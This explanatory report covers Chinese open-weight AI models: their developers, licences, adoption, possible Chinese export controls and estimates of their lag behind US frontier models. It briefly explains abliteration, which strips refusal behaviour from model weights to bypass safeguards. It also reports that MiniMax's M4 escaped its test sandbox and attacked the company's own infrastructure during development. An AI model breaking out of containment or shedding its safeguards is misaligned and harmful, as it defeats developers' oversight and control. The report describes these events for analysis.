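# Chinese open-weight AI models, their lag behind US frontier labs, and the levers for international AI safety

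## What are open-weight models, and who makes them in China?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it acquired in training, anyone can download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The US companies with the most capable models overall, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep those models' weights private and sell access over the internet. The Chinese models trail them by some months, so an ability that was recently available only under a US company's controls soon appears in a model whose weights nobody can withdraw. Much of the argument about AI safety between the two countries depends on that delay and on what anyone can still do after the weights are published.

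### Weights and what people do with them

A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. A program does this by turning the text into numbers, then multiplying and adding them with billions of other numbers, called weights or parameters. The program is short, and little of it is secret. Nearly everything the model learned is stored in the weights, so anyone who copies them has the model.

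Who can run a copy of an open-weight model depends largely on how many weights it has. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes, and rounding each to half a byte still leaves 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home graphics card holds, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Like most large Chinese releases now, the model is a mixture of experts, meaning that it is made up of many sub-networks and uses only a few of them, with about 104 billion weights in total, for each token. This reduces the computation but not the memory required, because the next token may need any of the sub-networks. Companies and universities can therefore run K3.1 Pro on rented data-centre chips, but hobbyists cannot.

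A good gaming card can hold some smaller models. Alibaba open-sourced one, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December 2026, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. Its name suggests it has 35 billion weights, which the same rounding would shrink to about 18 gigabytes. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that even smaller models, with under ten billion weights, made up roughly three quarters of downloads.

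The simplest use of the weights is to run the model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, did this to examine GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on CAISI's servers instead of using Z.ai's service. A Russian cloud company, MWS Cloud, likewise runs a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, selling access to it and processing every request inside Russia, according to CNews' *В GPT Model Hub от MWS Cloud стала доступна DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026).

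Holders of the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. This costs far less than training from scratch, since the model can already use language and has general knowledge. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes two cases: Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a Singaporean model for South-East Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a model for display-panel factories that the manufacturer BOE built on Chinese open models.

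The same access lets people remove behaviors from a model. Abliteration, for example, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and deletes it from the weights, so the model answers requests it used to decline. CAISI warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards by this and other methods. They can also upload the model, altered or not, for others to use. Lambert and Brand found that by February 2026, 70% of the new variants on Hugging Face descended from Chinese models.

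Companies and newspapers often call open-weight models "open source", which is a wider term. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. An open-source model would also come with its training data and training code, so that outsiders could rebuild and check it. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle publishes these for its Olmo models, but the big Chinese developers do not publish their training data. People's Daily explains that "open source" in AI mostly means open weights. A closed model is one that people can use only through a service run by its developer or a partner. They send text and get text back, but never hold the weights.

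### From chips to release

The amount of calculation needed to train a model is called compute, and supplying it takes chips and time. During pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. The developer trains it on good answers, has it attempt tasks with a checkable result, such as writing a program that has to pass a test, and reinforces whatever led to success. A developer can produce a new release through post-training alone. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Some developers also train on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. Anthropic and US officials accuse Moonshot of doing this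 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping people cause harm. Some are built into the model. The developer can train it to refuse certain requests, or keep dangerous material out of its training data. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. By the company's own figures, the model still solves 81% of the problems in an internal cyber test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. That reduction is modest, and others could fine-tune the model on the missing material.

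Other safeguards are part of the service around the model. A separate program reads requests and answers and blocks some of them, and the company keeps logs, checks who its customers are and closes accounts. CAISI measured the full abilities of the US models by testing versions with the service's safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. GLM-5.2 had no such safeguards to switch off, because they are not included with the weights.

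Developers often offer a model through their own service before publishing its weights. They can change the model for every user only until the weights are published. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, unveiled its M4 the same way on 3 December and hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, after internal and outside safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026).

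In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced that from the 14th it would answer every request for its older V4-Pro with the new V4.1-Flash. Customers of the service had no say, but anyone who had already downloaded V4-Pro, as CAISI had for its comparisons, could keep running it for as long as they liked. After publishing a model's weights, a developer still controls its own service, the terms of the licence (which it may have to enforce in court) and what it publishes next. It cannot fix flaws in other people's copies, see what they do with them, or take them back.

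### The developers

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, started the current wave in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Its current model, V4.1-Flash, has 552 billion weights and came out on 10 September 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it with almost no conditions. A minor update followed on 17 October, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. The company also plans a larger V4.1-Pro.

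Moonshot AI, founded in 2023, drew wide notice with Kimi K2, a model with one trillion weights that The Decoder covered in *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the company's K3.1 Pro is on Hugging Face for anyone to deploy. Moonshot's own licence lets users modify the model and pass it on, but a firm that sells access to it and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must first reach an agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

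Alibaba's Qwen is a family of models ranging from under a billion weights to trillions. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million Qwen downloads by March 2026, nearly twice the total for Llama, the family from the US company Meta. The newest open-weight Qwen model is the small Qwen4-35B-A3B. Alibaba also sells access to a model called Qwen4 Max.

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. The company released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. By early December, analysts were already including GLM-5.4 in price comparisons. Alibaba and Z.ai both released their 2025 models under permissive licences, Apache 2.0 for Qwen3 and MIT for GLM-4.5.

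Xiaomi, better known for phones, publishes the MiMo models. In January 2026 they handled 27% of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a site that passes requests on to many models. DeepSeek's models handled 31%. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has published some weights but keeps its main Doubao models closed.

These models are usually compared with closed US models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. US companies also publish open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron, Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi and Meta's Llama. On the chat ratings that Lambert and Brand use, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024, and Chinese models took the lead in total downloads the following summer. Compared with other models of their size, gpt-oss and Nemotron 3 Super still attracted unusually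 many users, while some large Chinese models attracted few.

Download counts call for some caution. People's Daily cites a ministry figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese models, while Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion by March 2026. The dates differ, and Lambert and Brand include only language models on Hugging Face. Automated systems also download the same file repeatedly, and a company that serves millions of people may download it once.

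### Releases since R1

The largest Chinese releases grew about fourfold in eighteen months, from R1's 671 billion weights to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, describes K3 as the largest open-weight model in the world at that time.

| Date | Model | What the developer released | Source |
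|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Weights, 671 billion | Lambert and Brand |
| April 2025 | Alibaba Qwen3 | Weights in many sizes | Lambert and Brand |
| July 2025 | Moonshot Kimi K2 | Weights, 1 trillion | The Decoder |
| 6 November 2025 | Moonshot Kimi K2 Thinking | Weights | CAISI |
| February 2026 | Alibaba Qwen3.5 | Weights | Lambert and Brand |
| 16 June 2026 | Z.ai GLM-5.2 | Weights | CAISI |
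| 27 July 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3 | Weights, 2.8 trillion | The Indian Express |
| Late July 2026 | Alibaba Qwen3.8 | Preview of a 2.4-trillion-weight model, with a promise of weights | Xinhua |
| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Weights, 552 billion | DeepSeek |
| 4 November 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weights, 2.8 trillion | Metro Libre |
| 3 December 2026 | MiniMax M4 | Service only, 2.74 trillion, with weights to follow | Mediasat |
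| 4 December 2026 | Alibaba Qwen4-35B-A3B | Weights, 35 billion | Global Times |

### What "alignment" means between countries

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. It overlaps with safeguards but also covers cases where a system does damage when nobody has asked for anything harmful. MiniMax reports that during development, its M4 model chained together several software vulnerabilities it had found, broke out of its sandbox (the sealed environment for tests) and attacked the company's own infrastructure. This was a test of skill if testers had told the model to try, but otherwise it was a failure of alignment, which a filter against malicious customers would not have prevented.

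"International AI alignment" can stand for three different aims, and progress on one may leave the others where they were.

One is aligned systems in every country. This is mostly an engineering problem, and countries do not need to share values to solve it, since "acceptable limits" will differ. CAISI put politically sensitive questions to Kimi K2 Thinking and found that its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A regulator in Beijing may consider that good behaviour and one in Washington a defect, but both would presumably object to a model that attacks its developer's servers. Open weights make alignment harder because a developer can align the model it publishes but cannot keep it aligned once someone else retrains it.

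Another aim is common safety rules, under which developers in different countries would face the same tests, danger thresholds and reporting duties. One such rule could require a review before a model's weights are released, like the one MiniMax promises. It would apply to the few companies able to train a large model, and it would have to take effect before release, because no one can control the weights afterwards.

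A third aim is restraint between states, where governments hold back from something they are able to do, for example by slowing the training of the most capable systems. The obstacle is rivalry. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes him and recounts asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes from US policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If so, no measured lag, however long, would persuade Washington to slow down.

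## Why do Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and will they continue?

An AI company that publishes its model's weights gives away the most expensive thing it makes. Once DeepSeek had released R1, anyone with enough chips could sell access to it, so the price of access could not rise far above the cost of renting those chips, as Taboga points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Companies that keep publishing weights presumably get something in return. Outside analysts have proposed half a dozen reasons, and the evidence, which comes mostly from what the companies do, supports some much better than others.

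### What the companies stand to gain

Many foreign customers hesitate to use services run by Chinese companies. Taboga notes that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence wherever their servers are. Customers who download the weights largely avoid this problem because their requests stay on machines they choose. In ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), analysts say openness has won Chinese companies trust, brand recognition and users around the world, but has cost them revenue.

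Rakuten, for example, launched its AI 3.0 in March as Japan's largest model, partly with government money. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The Japanese government seems unlikely to have helped fund a product that sent every request to DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

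Still, publishing weights earns a company only some trust. Banks, hospitals and public bodies want a supplier they can hold liable, which they don't get by downloading a model. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found almost no references to Qwen or DeepSeek in US patents, although researchers at US companies do work with Chinese models in their papers. It suggests that lawyers and compliance departments may prefer not to disclose such use.

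Another plausible reason is that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve all their customers. Publishing the weights lets cloud companies use their own chips to serve those customers. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers after it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand exceeded what it could serve. It had already promised the weights at launch, so the shortage that followed cannot have prompted that decision, though Moonshot may well have expected it.

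Outsiders can also improve a published model. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with versions that other people had fine-tuned. In every size class, the best fine-tuned versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests. The advantage was largest for small models and shrank as models grew, which may help explain why Alibaba publishes so many small Qwen models. It is a weaker reason to publish a model as large as Kimi K3, because few outsiders can afford to retrain it. Competitors can also study the improvements that outsiders make.

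Attracting researchers is the reason for publishing weights that is hardest to test. Researchers may well prefer an employer whose work everyone can see and use, but that effect is difficult to separate from the appeal of pay or a strong team.

Another reason is price competition. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. The gap was much smaller for Kimi K3, which cost $15 against $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its launch seems to have hurt other Chinese developers most. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in Z.ai's parent Zhipu fell 35% and MiniMax's fell 17%, while Nvidia's fell less than 5%. Taboga warns that other news moved markets on the same days. Even so, a small developer could understandably feel unable to charge for a closed model when a rival is about to give away one that is nearly as good.

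Large companies can more easily give their models away. Taboga compares them with the software firms of the 1990s that controlled distribution or infrastructure and profited when the software around it became free. By that logic, Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, should be among the companies most eager to publish weights, but it has recently become more selective about what it releases.

### How widely people use the models

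If Chinese companies publish weights to win users, the strategy has worked, though how well depends on the measure. Lambert and Brand count a download each time a person or program requests a model's files from Hugging Face, and assign each model to the country where its developer is headquartered. In the year to March 2026, total downloads of Chinese models grew nearly twelvefold from 97 million, while the US total rose from 177 million to 723 million and the European total from 65 million to 163 million. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

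Derivatives take work to make, so they may be better evidence than downloads. Lambert and Brand count a fine-tuned model if its uploader named one of their tracked models as its base and it has had more than five downloads. They exclude copies merely repackaged to run on home computers. The share based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% by February 2026, while the share based on European models fell from a peak of 58% to 4%.

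The change is even larger on OpenRouter. Among the ten open models with the most traffic each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to about 73% in fourteen months. In Taboga's figures, which also include closed models, the share of all OpenRouter traffic handled by the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in one week of January 2026 to 23% in a week of July, although their traffic nearly tripled. Switching models is easy on OpenRouter, so its customers probably switch faster than most companies.

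Chinese models' lead in quality over other open models is smaller than their lead in use. Lambert and Brand compared the best open model from each region on two public rankings. In Arena, people compare anonymous answers to the same question, while the Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines many tests. China leads on both, and they argue that even a slight advantage attracts many users because people choosing an open model usually take the best one available.

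Scientific papers give a better idea of who these users are. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models. Some names are ambiguous ("solar" usually refers to energy, not the model SOLAR), and many papers mention a model without using it, so Dunivin trained three text classifiers to filter the results. The first checked that an ambiguous name referred to a model, the second checked that the researchers had used it, and the third removed statements that ChatGPT had helped with tasks such as writing the paper. A DeepSeek model labelled the training examples for the first two, after Dunivin had checked its labels against 150 hand-marked passages for each task. The classifier for use agreed with the DeepSeek model's labels 89% of the time. The filtering left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

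Papers that use a single family of models are the best guide to what researchers prefer, because papers that compare many models will include some the researchers would not choose for their own work. In the first half of 2026, 44% of single-family papers used an open-weight family. Chinese families accounted for 60.5% of those papers, or roughly 27% of all single-family papers. Qwen alone appeared in 22%, and OpenAI's GPT models in 44%.

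Much of this demand comes from China. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that among those that used only one model family, 37% of papers listing a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9% of papers with no visible link to China. But Jin and colleagues found that US and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at similar rates. Both findings could be right if researchers outside China often test Qwen but seldom rely on it alone. Among papers that used several families, 62% included Qwen and 65% included GPT.

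### State encouragement and US restrictions

Chinese policy favoured open source well before R1. Jin and colleagues trace this support from the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015 through the 14th Five-Year Plan to the "AI Plus" opinions of 2025, which call for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". The documents connect openness with wider adoption, common technical standards and technological self-reliance. They show that the state approves of publication, which a Chinese company would be unwise to ignore. But ByteDance kept its main Doubao models closed under the same policies, so companies evidently had a choice.

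Jin and colleagues also argue that the United States pushed China towards open models. The US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Chinese developers could not count on access to the best US models either. When foreign suppliers might cut a company off, a model it can keep, alter and run on whatever chips it has becomes more valuable. If this is right, Chinese developers are likely to turn to open models when US policy tightens.

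To check, the researchers looked at forks, the copies developers make of a code project to work on it themselves. Around major US policy events, language-model projects associated with China gained an extra 0.143 forks per project per week, compared with an extra 0.012 for US projects. The difference was greatest around the chip controls. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that make models cheaper to adapt and run.

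These data establish timing rather than cause, and Jin and colleagues describe only an association. Comparing Chinese projects with American ones accounts for whatever affected both countries equally, but not for anything that mattered more in China. For instance, the chip controls of October 2022 came less than two months before ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not offer in China. Its absence gave Chinese developers a reason to want open models regardless of the chip controls. Forks also record what developers do with code that is already public, so they are weak evidence of why a company published its weights. US restrictions probably made openness more attractive, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because ByteDance and DeepSeek faced the same restrictions and made opposite choices.

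### Signs of closing

By early December 2026, Chinese companies were still publishing the weights of large models, but with more exceptions and conditions than a year earlier. The clearest exception is Alibaba, which unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without weights, as Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. It then published the weights of the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December. Releasing only the smaller model lets a company keep developers' attention and still sell its best model.

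Moonshot has kept publishing its largest models, on terms that protect its own business. Kimi K3's licence requires larger companies to reach an agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model, but exempts companies that use it only internally, according to TechInformed. DeepSeek's MIT licence sets no such condition. Moonshot also opens its own paid service before releasing the weights, so it can sell access before anyone else. The delay was eleven days for K3 and twelve for K3.1 Pro. MiniMax expects to release M4's weights a few weeks after the model's launch. These delays are short and have not clearly lengthened.

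Stock-market listings could make companies less willing to publish weights, since shareholders may object to giving the product away. Z.ai has kept publishing since it listed in January, including GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot may face more pressure to stop. Taboga cites reports that Moonshot was seeking a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly a hundred times its annual recurring revenue in June. Investors paying that price will expect sales to grow very quickly, and other companies that host Moonshot's models compete for those sales.

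### What Beijing might do

In July 2026, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Nine days after that report, Xi Jinping called for the world to "encourage open source", which some observers took as a promise that open-weight releases would continue. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) pointed to a later passage of the same speech, which asked for "security and controllability", and concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two goals.

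A concrete proposal came on 16 October, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). MOFCOM is the Ministry of Commerce, and it issued the draft with the Ministry of Science and Technology. They proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. By ChinaTalk's reading, a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three tests:

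- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage.

The largest Chinese training runs have used about a fifth of that compute, but ChinaTalk counts four models above the size limit, including Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* says the size test applies only to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or public safety. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), from the Chinese law firm JT&N, agrees with ChinaTalk that the tests are alternatives.

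The draft would treat open models more leniently. The Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the ministry's explanation that already published technology would fall outside the rules, and that companies wanting to open-source a restricted model could use simplified procedures such as automatic licensing. Selling foreigners online access to a model would not count as exporting it. The draft would therefore not ban open weights, but it would give the government a procedure it could later use to refuse a release. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, sees the draft as a demonstration that Beijing can shut off the supply of open models if it wants to.

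The only part already in force is a duty to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which might include publishing weights. The international law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) said on 20 November that the range of activities companies must register was still unsettled. JT&N warns companies not to treat the proposed easing for open source as if it already applied.

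Companies have continued to publish weights in the meantime. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is well above the size limit, nineteen days after registration began. The draft may even have given companies a reason to publish sooner, because anything released before the final rules would be exempt. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had won approval for global use of their models (AsiaOne, *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*, 2026). The account added that AI companies could continue selling "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). The announcement is encouraging for the companies, but it isn't a formal rule, and "global use" could just as easily mean online services as downloads.

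As of 4 December 2026, there was no final version of the list and no order to stop publishing weights. Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship model after the draft appeared, which might reflect the proposed controls or simply a wish to charge for its best model. Chinese companies will probably keep publishing the weights of smaller models, since these attract developers and most would fall below the proposed limits. It is less certain that they will keep doing so for their largest models. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion weights, which it could publish under the draft only while licences were still granted automatically.

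## How far behind the US frontier are Chinese models?

The better China's largest models are, the more the rest of the world loses if Chinese companies stop publishing them. Analysts usually express how good they are as a lag, the time between the best US models reaching some level of ability and the best Chinese models matching it. Most estimates from late 2026 put the lag at six or seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying the US is only "six to nine months ahead of China". In the same year, the press also reported a gap of just 2.7%. These claims can all be true because they rest on different tests and different ways of turning test scores into a gap.

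### From scores to months

A lag calculation starts with one overall score per model. A widely used one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests, or benchmarks. The ECI uses item response theory (IRT), a method from exam statistics that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, so a good result on a hard test counts for more.

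The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how AI models that took different tests can be rated on one scale. Each model has a single capability number. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. A program finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once, so a model can get a rating without taking every test. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

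The simplest way to convert scores into a lag in months is to find earlier US models with similar scores. Epoch gives Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, a score of 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, has 156.2, and its GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, has 158.6. So the US frontier passed K3's level between those dates, 4.4 to 5.3 months before K3 came out. In July, scaling01 got the same range using a preliminary score.

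The alternative is to draw a trend line through each country's record-setting models and measure how many months apart the lines are. This gave a lag of 6.1 months for the same date. The two methods give different results whenever the latest releases are above or below their country's line. One strong Chinese model immediately shortens the matched lag but moves the Chinese line only a little. A period of weak US releases has the same effect. For instance, GPT-5.3 Codex came out nearly a point below Epoch's line for the frontier, equivalent to about three weeks of progress.

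scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both countries alike and show whether the lag is growing. Their weakness is that they depend on the kind of curve one fits, and they hide real breaks in a trend. If K3 was the start of faster Chinese progress, a line fitted mostly to older models would take a while to show it.

Both methods measure backwards, from a Chinese model to the US models it has caught up with. Estimating how long a new US ability will stay exclusive requires a forecast. scaling01 made one for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, and put its ECI at about 161. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 in March 2027, eleven months after the launch, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months. The steeper separate lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it in late December 2026. The forward lag is longer than the backward one because the Chinese line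 rises more slowly than the American one. But Epoch later scored K3 almost two points above the preliminary figure, so a forecast made today would probably give a slightly shorter lag.

### Epoch's two comparisons

Epoch AI has tracked the gap between US and Chinese models since 2023. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the leading US model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, released in March 2023. When the series ended at the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

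Several have done so since. Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026 allow the series to be extended using the same rule. The lag grows by a day for each day without a better Chinese model, then drops when one appears. It was 7.7 months on 30 March, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus cut it to 4.4 the next day. By mid-July it was back up to 7.1 months, then K3 cut it to 4.4 again, and on 1 September it was 5.9. The lag averaged about six months over the eight months to 1 September, so a figure taken on the day of a big Chinese release makes China look closer than it usually is.

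Estimates from the end of the year are similar. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published on 3 December, puts China six to seven months behind, and 80,000 Hours says six and a half. An Epoch analysis put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk starts from Epoch's average and 80,000 Hours may well rely on the same data.

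Epoch AI also measures the gap between closed and open-weight models from any country. It found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one, and 8 ECI points below it. These two numbers seem to conflict, because the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a rise of 8 points should take nearly seven months.

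The explanation is in how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. Every ECI score is uncertain, so Epoch recalculates the whole index many times, each time from a random sample of its benchmark results, drawn with repeats (a method called bootstrapping). An open model counts as level with an earlier closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can still count as level. This rule shortens the lag in months but doesn't affect the gap in points, which is the average difference between the scores.

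If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's to count as caught up, the lag becomes six months. The top score rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 161.7 in late April 2026, much faster than the long-run rate, so 8 points took less time than usual. This probably explains the rest of the discrepancy.

Over the same five months of 2026, the rule Epoch uses for countries gives a US-China lag of about six months, the same as its stricter figure for open models. The four-month and seven-month figures therefore don't show that open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Chinese ones. The lags are likely to be similar because Chinese companies make nearly all the leading open-weight models. The two groups don't fully overlap, however. Qwen 3.6 Plus counts as Chinese but not as open, because Alibaba offered it only as a service. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open model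 from a US company. If more Chinese companies keep their best models closed, the gap between closed and open models could grow while the US-China gap stays the same.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most detailed official estimate of the lag is eight months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and concluded that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

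CAISI also uses IRT, but on individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has a capability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its capability equals the task's difficulty. This version has no separate slope for each task, so it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well.

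The formula implies that the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e to the power θ − δ. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI reports capability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which 200 points multiply the odds by three. This looks like a rounded form of the usual Elo rule, in which 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

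GPT-5.5, the best US model in the comparison, scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, each give or take 28 points. At ten times per 400 points, a difference of 460 makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. Dividing by 14 leaves V4 with odds of about 0.64 to 1, or a 39% chance. (With CAISI's rounded factor of three, it would be 42%.)

Nine benchmarks in five domains make up the published results. The figures are the percentage of tasks solved.

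| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
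| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 solved every problem in OTIS-AIME 2025, so its odds there have no finite value. In the other rows, the odds differ by much less than a factor of 14. On the cyber benchmark, for example, they differ by about a factor of five. The factor of 14 applies to a single task of a given difficulty. The gap across a whole benchmark is smaller partly because both models nearly always solve some of its tasks and neither can solve others.

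V4 is close to GPT-5.5 on mathematics, science and SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. It does much worse on PortBench, where a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI built PortBench and keeps the tasks private, so no developer can have trained on them.

The public scores make V4 look closer to the frontier than it is, possibly because DeepSeek tuned the model to the public tests. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models do this more than others, because their models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, has almost the same pair of software scores as V4, so the drop may not be specific to Chinese models. SWE-Bench Verified may have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones, while PortBench does this better.

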